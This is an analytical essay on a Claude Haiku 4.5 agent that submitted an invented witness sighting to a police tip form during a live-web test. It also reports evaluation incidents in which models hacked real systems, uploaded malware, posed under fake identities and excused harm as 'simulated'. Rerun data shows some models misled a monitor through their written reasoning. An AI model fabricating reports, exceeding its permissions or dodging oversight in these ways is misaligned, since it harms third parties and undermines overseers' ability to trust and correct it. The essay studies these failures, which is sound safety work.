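Haiku 4.5 was less prone to guess than many other models, just as it was less prone to cheat. In November 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis introduced AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 factual questions that takes a point off for each wrong answer. Of the questions Haiku 4.5 failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to only about a quarter and declined the rest, the best result among the leading models in the launch comparison. A general tendency to guess is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation for the invented witness statement.

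But the form was also unlike a quiz. "I don't know" is an obvious possible answer to a quiz question, and the model had presumably met thousands of such questions in training. A tip form has no equivalent except leaving it alone, and a model that had just set itself the task of using the form may not have treated that as an answer. The reluctance that Lindsey and colleagues found concerns questions about people the model doesn't recognise, so there is no particular reason to expect an empty text box to trigger it.

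A bigger difficulty is that p, the chance of being right, was zero. Someone guessing a birthday might be right one time in 365, but Haiku 4.5 could not have seen anyone on a Philadelphia street. Any scoring that checked the truth would therefore have given the invention no points, even without a penalty for errors. Exam-style guessing explains the tip only if training counted something other than a true answer as right.

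### What "I recall seeing someone" could have been

There are at least four ways to read the sentence, and they differ in what would have to be true inside the model. "Belief" here means only information that a model relies on consistently, so that it acts on that information and gives the same answer when someone rephrases the question.

One explanation, the closest to the everyday sense of hallucination, is that the model had a false belief. It would have had to represent itself as someone with a past, who had been near that street around the time of the killing. There is some precedent for this. In Project Vend, a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small office shop, the model claimed to have gone in person to sign a contract at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home address of the cartoon family in The Simpsons. It then said it would wear a blue blazer and a red tie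 to deliver goods. But that model had been running the shop for weeks and the episode lasted many messages, whereas Haiku 4.5 produced three sentences on a page it had just opened.

On the usual definition, a liar asserts something they believe is false in order to make someone else believe it. To have lied, Haiku 4.5 would have needed an accurate belief that it had seen nobody, and an aim that involved the police thinking otherwise. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren et al., 2025) offers a way to test the belief. It first asks a model a neutral question to establish what the model believes, then puts it under pressure to state the opposite, and compares the answers. If someone asked Haiku 4.5 plainly whether it had ever seen a person near that street, it would presumably answer that it is an AI and hasn't. That would establish the belief. The aim is harder to establish, and nobody has suggested what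 the model stood to gain by misleading the police.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a third possibility in his essay *On Bullshit* (1986). A liar keeps track of the truth in order to avoid it, whereas a bullshitter chooses words for their effect without caring whether they are true. In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued that this describes language models better than "hallucination" does, because a person who hallucinates misperceives the world, while a model that produces likely text doesn't perceive it at all. They called output "soft" bullshit if it shows indifference to truth without any intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. On this reading, the model could have written the tip because it suited the box, without representing the sighting as true or false.

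As a claim about everything that models write, this goes too far. A model that declines three quarters of the questions it can't answer is tracking something about its own knowledge. Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, made indifference a matter of degree. They estimate how probable a model considers each of many statements, record whether the model asserts it, and compute the correlation r between the two. Their Bullshit Index is

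1 − |r|.

An honest model asserts statements it assigns a high probability to, so r is near 1 and the index is near 0. A consistent liar asserts statements it assigns a low probability to, so r is near −1, but the index is again near 0 because its assertions still depend on its beliefs. If the assertions are unrelated to the beliefs, r is near 0 and the index is near 1. Training on human approval raised the index in the paper's experiments. Calculating the index requires many statements, so nobody can do it for a single tip, but Anthropic could do it for all the forms its automated process filled in.

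Anthropic reads the sentence as sample text. An author of a grammar book who prints "I saw the thief yesterday" has neither lied nor made a mistake, because printing an example isn't asserting it. This reading requires the model to have represented its task as producing an example, and the instructions give some support for that, since they asked for "example tasks". The reading doesn't require the model to have represented the website as a mock-up, since a person can write sample text on a real form.

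Anthropic's sentence, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, contrasts example content with "trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal". It addresses only two readings, sample text and a lie, and omits false belief and indifference. Evidence that the model had no deceptive aim would rule out a lie but would not count against either of the omitted readings.

### "Matching the description"

The three words that Anthropic itself singled out, by noting that the page described no perpetrator, are the best test the public has.

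The tip's contents only partly fit a false belief. Appeals for witnesses often include a description, and the model may have "remembered" one that the page didn't contain. That would be a hallucination in the strict sense, and a natural one, but it would be a mistake about what the page said, whereas the tip claims a sighting on a street. The tip also gives no detail about the person, such as a coat, a car or a direction of travel, which a model that represented itself as having seen someone would have had a reason to include.

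The phrase would be a clumsy lie, because it refers to a description that the police had never published on that page. A detective might ask which description it meant, and could spot the problem by looking at the department's own website. Inventing a man in a grey jacket would have been an easier way to deceive the detective. Haiku 4.5 is a small model and might lie badly, so the phrase doesn't rule out a lie, but it is evidence against one that involved any planning.

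Indifference and sample text both easily explain the wording. "Matching the description" is a stock phrase, and a model trained on many crime stories will produce it when generating something that sounds like a tip. Nothing would make it check the page first. "May have information", "someone" and "in the area" are similar, and vague in the way that Liang and colleagues class as weasel words, though real witnesses hedge too.

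The phrase therefore leaves two readings, which an experiment might distinguish. Researchers could show the model the same page offline and instruct it to use the form only if it had real information about the case. If the model had been writing sample text, the new purpose should lead it to leave the form alone or say that it knows nothing. If it still produced a sighting, indifference would be the better description.

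Repeated runs would help test whether the model held a false belief. *Role play with large language models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) points out that a model with a wrong fact stored in its weights will tend to give the same wrong answer each time, while a model that is making things up will vary its answers. If twenty runs on the police page produced a man, a woman, a parked van and an overheard argument, it would be hard to argue that the model remembered any of them. Twenty nearly identical tips would be less informative, because a model making up a tip could also repeat a stock phrase.

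### From the text to the button

Even a complete explanation of why the model wrote the sentence would not explain why it clicked "submit". Anthropic filed the incident under the submission of sensitive forms, a category that would also cover a truthful but pointless message to the same address.

One reply is that hallucination explains both why the model invented the statement and why it sent it. If the model took its invented text as fact, it had an excellent reason to send it, because a witness to something near a murder ought to tell the police. The closing request for contact would make sense too. The way language models work gives this reply some support. Whatever a model has written becomes part of the input for its next step, so a sentence already in the text box becomes part of the situation the model responds to. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang et al., 2023)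 found that models that had given a wrong answer went on to invent false support for it.

The same experiments also weaken the reply. When asked about the false supporting claims separately, GPT-4 recognised 87 percent of them as wrong. It had continued from its mistake without relying on it in any lasting way, which falls short of a belief in the sense above.

The order of events is another problem. Haiku 4.5's instructions were to generate a task and then perform it, so it had probably decided to use the form before it wrote the message. A belief that arose during the writing can't have caused that decision and could only have removed a reason to stop afterwards. The belief isn't needed to explain the click either, since performing a task that consists of sending a tip includes sending it. The reply works only if the model opened the page, falsely remembered being a witness and chose its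 task for that reason, which would be a strange thing to find in the transcript.

### Hallucination and reward together

"Hallucination" describes a kind of output, and bad training incentives are one possible cause of it, so commentators who treat the two as rival explanations are comparing a description with a cause. Kalai and his colleagues include both in one account, in which the model guesses because guessing scored well. This does not require reward hacking, since guessing breaks no rule.

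Transluce, a research laboratory that examines AI systems, found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 repeatedly claimed to have run code that it had no means of running, in one case on a laptop of its own. The laptop claim is a made-up personal experience, much like the sighting in Claude's witness statement. In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), Transluce suggested that training might be partly responsible, because a model rewarded only for correct final answers gains nothing by admitting what it couldn't do.

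The scoring formula needs one change to apply to the tip. If the model did practise on mock forms, p is the chance that the grader accepts the entry, true or not. Suppose a grader accepts 90 percent of realistic inventions. An invention then scores 0.9 on average with no penalty, and 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 with the penalty of 3 that deterred guessing on the quiz. A blank form scores 0. The penalty does little here because the grader rarely applies it. This change also removes the difficulty about p being zero, since a grader could accept an entry nearly every time even if the sighting could never be true.

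Rewards may not be necessary to explain the invented statement either. Even a version of the model saved before reinforcement learning would probably put a sighting in a tip form, because people write sightings in tip forms.

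## Mistaking a real website for a test

If Haiku 4.5 took the police page for a practice form that nobody reads, its only error was thinking the page wasn't real. A made-up sighting on a practice form would have done no harm.

No named commentator appears to have argued that Claude Haiku 4.5 invented the tip because it mistook a real website for a test. Anthropic's remark about "example content" comes close, but it leaves open whether the model thought the site was real. The explanation comes from the summer's break-ins during hacking exercises. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, a Next Web news report on those incidents, gives the shortest version: "The environment lied to the model by accident, and the model believed it." Anthropic had given a similar account on July 30 and largely retracted it six weeks later. Applied to Philadelphia, the explanation is a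 hypothesis whose strength depends on how similar the tip is to those incidents.

### What the hypothesis requires

This explanation holds only if the model believed that sending the form would affect nobody outside the test, and if it would have acted differently had it known that the form could affect real people.

The second premise is needed because a mistake explains an action only if the person would have acted differently without it. Suppose an actor fires a prop gun that turns out to be loaded. The mistake explains the shot if the actor would not have fired a gun known to be loaded, but not if the actor would have fired anyway.

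Haiku 4.5 was in a test on July 18, so if it represented itself as being in one, it was right. Its mistake would have been to infer that the website was part of the test and that nobody would read what it sent. That inference is usually safe because most tests of language models run in sealed settings, but this one ran on the live web.

"Believed" can also mean several things. The model might have relied throughout on a settled belief that the page was a mock-up, and would have said so if asked. It might have been uncertain and gone ahead anyway. That would be hard to excuse, because even a 10 percent chance that the page was real meant a 10 percent chance of misleading a murder inquiry for the sake of an example. Or it might never have considered whether the page was real, in which case "confusion" is the wrong word, because the model had not mistaken the page for anything.

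### Haiku 4.5's record with staged tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it may be in a test. Before releasing Haiku 4.5, Anthropic ran it through three families of far-fetched scenarios that gave it an opening to commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. According to the system card passage reproduced by Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, Haiku 4.5 gave "many clear examples" of saying that it was in a test in all three families, as Sonnet 4.5 had before it. Anthropic expected that Haiku 4.5 had also recognised the tests in runs where it didn't say so. The company withheld the full results because it did not trust them to show how the model would behave in a real situation of that kind.

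So Haiku 4.5 readily applied the idea of a test to its own situation, which gives the first premise some support. But those scenarios really were tests, and the passage includes no figure for how often Haiku 4.5 mistook real situations for staged ones. A police page about an unsolved killing is also a much more ordinary thing to come across than an invitation to commit blackmail.

Anthropic withheld its results because a model that spots a test may behave better than it otherwise would. The hypothesis about the tip requires the opposite, that a model behaves worse when it spots a test. Both could be true of the same model, because a scenario about blackmail looks like a test of ethics, in which the good answer is to refuse, while a form on a mock website looks like a test of filling in forms.

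A model could also reach the wrong answer by sound reasoning. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 99 of every 100 websites it visited in training were mock-ups, and that a page as detailed as the police page is 20 times as likely to appear among real sites as among mock-ups. The odds of a mock-up start at 99 to 1 and fall to 99 to 20, or about 5 to 1, so a model that weighed the evidence perfectly would still put the chance of a mock-up at 83 percent. Anthropic's September 9 assessment raised a similar possibility, that its models may lean toward concluding they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain, because many of its training environments are simulations.

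### Four break-ins

That assessment covers four incidents, involving four models and seven runs. In each, Anthropic had given a model a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a practice target. One outside company had built all the exercises. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

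An internal research model came closest to a settled belief that it was in a test. After its practice target shut down on schedule, the model searched for it, reached the public internet and spent about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) reasoning about whether what it had found was real. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet. It then broke into a system belonging to an unrelated company, and stopped when it recognised a real company's name. When Anthropic replayed the part of the run where the model decided it was in a replica, it reached the same conclusion 75 percent of the time.

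Claude Mythos 5 held the same view with less support. It uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Its written reasoning kept describing the internet as simulated. Anthropic later showed other copies of Mythos 5 each output from the run separately and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies judged that 79 percent of the outputs indicated a real system. During the run, the model clearly labelled incoming evidence as real only three times, in about 1 percent of its actions.

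An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 seems to have barely considered the question. It never described its surroundings as simulated in its written reasoning. In 87 percent of that reasoning it treated the systems it was attacking as part of the exercise, and in 1 percent it raised the possibility that they belonged to someone unconnected with the exercise. The model had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, and when the command to do so failed, it tried seven more times.

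Claude Opus 4.7 doesn't fit the hypothesis. When Anthropic interrupted copies of its run to ask, it answered 89 percent of the time that the company it was attacking was real, and 75 percent of the time that it had permission. Its mistake was about what it was allowed to do. Haiku 4.5 may have made the same mistake, identifying the police site as real but treating sending a form as permitted because its instructions did not forbid it.

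Anthropic found two faults across the incidents. The first, "biased reasoning" (called "motivated reasoning" in its August 31 post), is interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that favour justifying the model's actions. The second, "recklessness", is a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could lead to harm. Each fault weakens one premise of the innocent explanation. If the reasoning was biased, the model believed nothing was real partly because that belief justified continuing. If the model was reckless, it might have continued even if it had known the website was real.

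### Whether knowing would have stopped them

Anthropic could test the second premise directly. It took the transcript of an incident, edited it at a chosen point, reran the model from there many times, and counted how often the model still misbehaved.

| Model | Edit to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | More signs that the internet was real | About 45% still acted out of bounds, the same as without the edit |
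| Mythos 5 | A line stating that the host was live on the public internet | 0% continued by the same route; 22% looked for a simulated one |
| Research model | None | 5.5% backed off |
| Research model | A fictitious company name in place of the real one | 0% backed off |
| Research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real | 100% backed off |
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% acted against the company's site |
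| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the business was years old | 67% acted against it |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | 23% acted against it, nearly all by only reading pages or data |
| Opus 4.7 | A firm note from the operator forbidding access | 0% acted against it |

The result for Mythos 5 is the strongest evidence against the hypothesis. With the added signs, the share of reruns in which the model's reasoning allowed that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but its actions barely changed. In one rerun it wrote that it was looking at either the real thing or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless". Only a flat statement of fact turned it away from the original plan.

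Still, the flat statement worked, and so did its equivalent for the research model. A defender of the second premise can say that both models would have stopped if they had really known. This seems fair for the research model. For Mythos 5, it depends on how much certainty counts as knowing. If knowing requires being told explicitly that the surroundings are real, that standard would excuse almost anyone, since people are rarely told this.

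Continuing to act also made Mythos 5 less likely to reconsider. When Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, the model stopped at once in 90 percent of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 percent if it had taken three turns since. In its answers about harm, it acknowledged possible real-world effects as much as 88 percent of the time soon after settling on its plan. By action 250 of nearly 1,900, it did so only about 15 percent of the time, though it had learned nothing in between that justified the change.

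Anthropic then built a simulated version of the situation, with no solution within the rules, and used it to compare models. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent, the newer Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent and Claude Opus 5 in 31 percent. Faking an identity and deceiving a person both counted as severely harmful, so this measure is closer to a false witness statement than most measures in the field are. The rates are probably higher than a fixed scenario would produce, because a second AI system ran the scenario and tried to draw out bad behaviour.

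In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had expressed the view that something about its situation was fake. For Mythos 5, this meant the whole environment in 76 percent of those runs. In the other 24 percent, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people it met were bots or actors. (A model could take the police website for real in the same way and still assume that nobody would read the form.)

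No model did serious harm while describing everything as real, which fits the hypothesis but is weaker evidence than it seems. The environment was in fact a simulation, so the models that doubted it was real were right. The pattern also doesn't show whether the belief came before the decision to act. A model that decides to act and then needs a justification will produce the same correlation as one that acts because it believes nothing is real.

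### The British case

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had a similar incident in July, but it had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on August 4, covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. The other five models did not do so in any of their 44 combined runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 invented several identities and used them to press a volunteer software maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

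In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. The prompt can't be the whole cause, because in other runs the agent broke the rules even though it had the instructions it needed. UK AISI could not tell at the time how much the agent believed the situation was fictional, and described its evidence as mixed.

Two fuller assessments followed on October 23, and both counted against the idea of an honest mistake. For the institute, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the exercise as a simulation and questioned the models about its limits. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people, which directly contradicts the second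 premise. The team found similar but less prominent results in models from other developers.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that Anthropic's assessment called Mythos 5's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Two weeks earlier, the company had used much milder language about Haiku 4.5's false tip, which was also a message from an invented person. The difference in scale could justify the milder language, since Mythos 5 kept up several false identities in pursuit of a goal, while Haiku 4.5 wrote three sentences with no goal that anybody has identified.

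The two organisations disagreed about why newer models behaved better in the rebuilt exercise. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives the competing explanations as improved training and awareness of being evaluated. If the newer models behaved well because they recognised the test, their scores are a poor guide to how they would behave on a live website. The same problem led Anthropic to withhold Haiku 4.5's results a year earlier.

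### Why a model's own account is weak evidence

If Anthropic released the transcript of the tip and it contained the sentence "this is only a test site", that sentence alone would not be enough to show that the model believed it, though many readers would take it as proof. Anthropic made roughly the same inference on July 30. Its models had kept calling the internet a simulation, so the company reported that they appeared to have believed it was one. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

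A model can write "this is only a simulation" because it sincerely believes it or because the claim is a convenient excuse. Suppose, for illustration, that it writes this in 90 percent of the runs where the belief drives its action and in 60 percent of the runs where it would have acted anyway. The sentence is then only 1.5 times as likely when the belief drives the action, so a reader who started at even odds should put the probability that it did at 60 percent. Reruns of Mythos 5 suggest that models may often write the sentence even when they would have acted anyway, since that model kept describing its situation as a simulation, and acting on that description, despite a great deal of contrary evidence.

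The answers also depend on who seems to be reading them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of its answers to an ordinary follow-up question, and in 27 percent when the question described the answer as a private note its operators would not read. When it conceded some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the concession in 56 percent of those cases, answering that the environment was certainly simulated, and it stopped or scaled back in only 7 percent. At least some of these answers can't have been honest reports of a stable belief.

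Anthropic also looked for signs of the belief inside the model, using tools that translate its internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated, one of the tools picked up a signal that they were real. The tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic considered the result inconclusive on its own.

A model's written reasoning can also mislead automated monitors. Anthropic ran an existing monitoring system, based on a language model, over the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor accepted the explanation in Mythos 5's reasoning that everything was simulated, and flagged only about 1 percent of the actions. With the reasoning removed, so that it saw only the actions and their results, it flagged about half.

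Based on their results, Järviniemi and colleagues recommended that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault in the model even when its reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, though it leaves open what the model believed.

Whether or not the transcript mentions a test, it would not settle whether Haiku 4.5 thought the website was real. The model reasons at length only when someone switches that mode on, so the transcript may contain no reasoning about the website. Anthropic also expected the model to recognise tests without mentioning it, so a transcript without such a remark would not show that it thought the page was real. Asking Haiku 4.5 now would be even less reliable, because a new copy has no memory of July 18 and could only read the record and come up with a plausible reason.

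### From hacking exercises to a tip form

The cases differ most in what people told the models. In the four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September, the instructions said there was no internet access. A model that relied on them would start with a wrong assumption, and the question is why it kept that assumption. Nothing public shows that anyone told Haiku 4.5 the websites were simulated. Its rules were even weak evidence that the websites were real, because a ban on purchases and on entering personal data makes most sense if the shops and the people are real.

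The distortions in Mythos 5's reasoning also grew over hundreds of actions, as it pursued a goal it couldn't reach honestly. Haiku 4.5 had a working page and presumably needed only a few steps, so similar distortions had little time to develop and it had no failure to explain away. It is also a smaller model with different training, so the other models' rates of biased reasoning can't be applied to it. Anthropic's test of biased reasoning covered eleven models but not Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5, from the same autumn, was in the group with the highest scores, but that is at most weak evidence about Haiku 4.5.

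One finding from the September assessment resembles the tip. Anthropic searched its training records for cases in which a model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive on a fake website or application and excused it on the grounds that the setting was simulated. It found such cases in about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes, mostly in tasks that used a graphical interface. In some faulty tasks, the intended solution was unavailable, so the model tried other things, including making up data. In other settings, it submitted invented personal or financial information on application forms. In one example, it lacked the verification number for a payment card, so it entered a made-up one and reasoned that the environment was simulated.

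During training, Mythos 5 filled in a web form with invented facts, believing the website was fake. Under the hypothesis, Haiku 4.5 did nearly the same thing in Philadelphia, although Mythos 5 was right about the website. The behaviour also shows that Anthropic's training for at least one later model included mock websites with forms to fill in. Training of this kind is also necessary for the explanation that Haiku 4.5 carried over a harmless habit from practice. The behaviour was rare and became rarer as Mythos 5's training went on, so rewards do not seem to have been strengthening it. Anthropic published no comparable figure for Haiku 4.5.

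A settled belief that the site was a test therefore looks like the least likely of the three conditions, because Haiku 4.5 had no instruction suggesting it and little time to form it. The model may have been uncertain, but if it had weighed the chance of reaching a real detective, it could easily have picked another task on the same page. The question probably never came up. The model had to produce an example task, the page had a form, and nothing in the process required it to consider who would read the result. This is a guess from the circumstances, and the transcript could show otherwise.

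If the guess is right, the model held no belief about the site, so the first premise is false as stated. A weaker premise replaces it, that the model never considered whether the police would read its message. The second premise might still hold, because the model might well have refrained if something had made it consider this.

Researchers could check this by rerunning the task on an offline copy of the page with three versions of the prompt. The first would say that the site is live and that investigators read every message, and the second would say that the site is a mock-up. The third would only ask the model to write down, before acting, whether the site is real. If that question alone stopped the false sightings, the model had originally failed to consider whether the site was real. If the model still invented sightings when asked the question but stopped when told the site was live,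 a mistaken belief that the site was a test would be the better explanation. If it invented them equally often in all three versions, its view of the website had nothing to do with the tip.

The weakness of this experiment is that the offline copy would itself be a mock-up. A model that is good at spotting tests might disbelieve the claim that investigators are reading, and correctly conclude that its message could not mislead anyone.

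## Unclear instructions on a live website

Haiku 4.5's instructions didn't clearly forbid sending the tip, so the model could have sent it without being confused about the police site. On this view, the people who designed the test are at fault. This explanation doesn't require a theory of what happened inside the model, and most of the evidence for it comes from Anthropic's own account.

### The rules and the gap

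Anthropic had barred the model from buying anything, logging in, opening new accounts and giving out personal data. It had also told the model not to "submit anything destructive", but had not forbidden sending forms in general, according to a sentence from the company's report quoted by ABC News. The sentence is Anthropic's summary of the prompt, so any argument that depends on the word "destructive" could fail if the prompt was worded differently.

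Most of these rules name specific actions, such as logging in or buying something, which a model can recognise from its next step without predicting the consequences. The ban on destructive submissions names a harm, so the model has to predict what a message will do after it arrives. Lawyers call this the difference between rules and standards. Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) illustrates it with a law against driving faster than 55 miles an hour and a law against driving at an excessive speed. The 55-mile limit is easy to follow, but it allows someone to drive at 50 in thick fog. A ban on excessive speed would prevent that only if the driver has good judgement.

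Anthropic's list works like the 55-mile limit for everything its writers thought of, and leaves the rest to one loosely worded standard.

The model seems to have followed the rules that named specific actions. The empty name and contact fields suggest that an explicit rule against submitting forms would have had a fair chance of working, though one run can't prove much.

A model looking for a typical task will tend to pick the one the page is meant for, but on many kinds of page the rules happened to block that task.

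| Page | Obvious example task | Rule against it |
|---|---|---|
| Online shop | Buy something | No purchases |
| Social network | Write a post | No logging in, no new accounts |
| Newsletter | Subscribe | No personal data |
| Police page that takes anonymous tips | Send a tip | None, unless a false tip is "destructive" |

The ban on personal data would have blocked many forms by accident, because so many ask for a name or an email address, but it did not block forms that accept anonymous messages. There may have been few of these, but organisations tend to offer them for reporting crimes, abuse and misconduct at work, where a false message can do real damage.

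A small gap also matters more in an automated test than in ordinary use. Anthropic runs a single evaluation task hundreds or thousands of times, according to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한*, the Korean summary of its report. Suppose, with an invented figure, that the model sends a harmful false message on one random page in 10,000. The chance of at least one such message in n page visits is

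1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ.

At a rate of one failure per 10,000 visits, the chance of at least one failure is about 10 percent over 1,000 visits, 63 percent over 10,000 and over 99 percent over 50,000. Someone watching a few dozen runs before launch would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

### Whether a false tip is "destructive"

Novaknown wrote that a false sighting in a murder case "did not count as destructive". That describes the outcome fairly, since the rule didn't stop the tip. But nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the model's reasoning involved the rule at all, or what the people who wrote the rule intended.

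In computing, a destructive operation is one that deletes or overwrites something. The tip was not destructive in this sense, because it added an entry to the police records without removing anything. Training on a lot of code will have exposed a model to this meaning constantly. The rest of the list also supports this reading, since it mostly protects accounts, identities and money.

False evidence can be destructive in the everyday sense, because it can damage a murder investigation. Years later, a defence lawyer might ask why nobody had followed up a report of somebody else near the scene. Pennsylvania law makes it a misdemeanour to pretend to give the police information about an offence while knowing that one has none. Still, most people would more readily call a false tip harmful or dishonest than destructive, and either of those words in the prompt would have left much less room for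 argument.

Anthropic could easily test how much the wording mattered by showing Haiku 4.5 the list of rules and asking whether a made-up tip to homicide detectives would break any of them. If it usually answered yes, the model understood the rule well enough but failed to apply it at the time, and a better word might not have helped. If it usually answered no, the wording is more to blame.

The designers could have anticipated this kind of problem without foreseeing a murder tip. They had already thought about what an agent might do to real shops and real accounts, and a form that sends a message to a stranger would have been a reasonable addition to that list. They could argue that they had no warning, since Al Jazeera, as cited by Novaknown, described the tip as the first known case of an AI system sending a false tip to the authorities. Anthropic also seems to have considered this kind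 of exercise fairly safe, since its review of old transcripts began with cybersecurity tests and left "lower-risk" ones like this until last.

### A task nobody asked for

When people ask an agent to fill in a form, they usually give it a purpose and some facts, so a missing fact is a reason to go back to them. Anthropic's guide to automating repetitive web tasks gives the example of a user with three forms for registering new suppliers and a spreadsheet of the suppliers' details. Claude matches the spreadsheet to the fields on each form and flags missing data so that someone can check it before submission.

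Haiku 4.5 had no user to consult. It wrote the task itself and then carried it out, and no person wanted the tip sent. If the task was something like "submit a tip about this case", no one else could supply the missing facts. An agent can often settle a doubtful case by considering whether the person it is working for would want the action, but Haiku 4.5 had no such person. It could only have considered what Anthropic wanted from the exercise, and "generating and performing example tasks" is not very informative about that, because "performing" a task can mean doing it for real or only acting it out.

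The instructions didn't exclude the tip form, and they also told the model to look for the sort of thing people do on a page and then do it. Because this page's main form asked for tips, that led the model almost directly to the form. The instructions therefore explain part of the model's choice of task as well as its permission to submit, though it could still have chosen a task that sent nothing to anyone, such as checking which fields were required.

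Anthropic's reasons for testing on the live web are also weaker here than elsewhere. Many of its evaluations require a model to find obscure information. According to the Korean summary, such searches are hard to imitate offline, and developers run the public versions of these evaluations on the real internet so that their scores are comparable. A model that makes up its own tasks on random pages presumably isn't producing a score to compare with those of other companies' models. If the designers wanted the variety of the real web, the model could have read varied pages without sending anything to the people who run them.

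### Anthropic's concession and its reply

Anthropic accepts part of the criticism. According to the Korean summary, it thinks it might have avoided some of the failures if its test tasks had clearly stated the targets, the permitted actions and the limits on network access. But it says people give models ambiguous tasks every day, so it can't rely on clear instructions and also uses other defences, including alignment training (training a model to behave as its developers intend) and classifiers (programs that screen what a model does).

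The concession covers "some" of the report's cases and doesn't specify whether the tip is one of them. The tip probably should be included, because of the three things Anthropic lists, permitted actions were the one plainly missing from the instructions in Philadelphia.

The reply is right about ordinary use. Businesses that buy access to Haiku 4.5 will not write a complete list of things it mustn't do, and an agent that needs one isn't safe to put on the web. The reply is also stronger than it would have been a month earlier. In its September assessment of the break-ins, Anthropic wrote that such misbehaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The October cases were much milder, but they came from everyday work such as web searches, data collection and filling in forms.

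The reply is less convincing, though, as a defence of this particular test. Ordinary users are vague because they are busy or don't know what can go wrong. Anthropic knew its own model, chose the live web and could easily have added a line about forms. The test's vagueness was also unrealistic, because few users ask an agent to go to a random page and make up something to do there.

Few outsiders have commented on the design. Novaknown quotes Venkat Margapuri of Villanova University, whose view appeared in the Philadelphia Inquirer's coverage, as calling unauthorised form submission "a high-risk action". If he is right, submitting a form belonged on the list with making a purchase, as something an agent should do only with specific permission. Anthropic's instructions arguably did authorise the submission, but the police had not, because their form was for people with information about the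 killing and the model had none.

Bot Mutiny reports that Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a former head of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, responded to the disclosures by calling for "independent, credible, third-party verification" of AI systems. He was not discussing the wording of this prompt, but an outsider who read its rules before the test might well have asked about forms.

### The condition and the cause

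Suppose Anthropic had given the same instructions to a temporary worker using a browser. On the police page, the worker might have looked up the date of the killing or, if careless, typed "test" into the form and sent it. A careful worker would not have told homicide detectives that they remembered seeing someone near the scene. If they had, the lack of an instruction forbidding it would have been a poor excuse.

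Instructions between people rule out things that nobody mentions. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines someone who is told to show the children a game and teaches them to gamble with dice. The person who gave the instruction can truthfully say they didn't mean that sort of game, even if they hadn't thought of dice at the time. Similarly, when Anthropic asked for an example task, it didn't mean inventing a witness statement for police.

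A defender of the explanation can answer that Haiku 4.5 is not a temporary worker, and that its designers knew this and should have written the instructions to suit it. This is a fair criticism of Anthropic, but a defender who makes it concedes much of the argument. The instructions were then inadequate partly because the model didn't supply an exclusion that a careful person would have supplied without thinking.

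Clear instructions don't always work either. In a related test, Anthropic told Claude to fill in forms and stop before the final step. Several times it submitted the form anyway, "expecting there to be an additional confirmation page", according to Anthropic's report, as quoted in Novaknown. Claude apparently misjudged which click would send the form, so this looks like a mistake about the page rather than disregard for the rule. The test doesn't show that a ban on forms would have failed in Philadelphia. Stopping one click short of submission is easy to get wrong, but a ban on using forms at all would probably have led Haiku 4.5 to choose a different task.

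If so, the police would have received no tip had the instructions included the missing rule. But the tip also depended on the live connection, the random choice of page and the model's readiness to invent a sighting. Asking what would have prevented the tip doesn't show which of these factors caused it and which only allowed it.

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré drew that line in *Causation in the Law* (1959) by asking what is normal. A house fire needs oxygen, but nobody calls oxygen the cause, because houses that don't burn down contain it too. In a factory that has to keep oxygen out of a process, an oxygen leak could well be the cause of a fire. For a browser agent in everyday use, permission to submit forms is like the oxygen in a house, since an agent that can't submit them is of limited use. In a test where nobody needed any form sent, the permission is more like the leak. People who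 disagree about whether the instructions "caused" the tip may only disagree about which setting to treat as normal.

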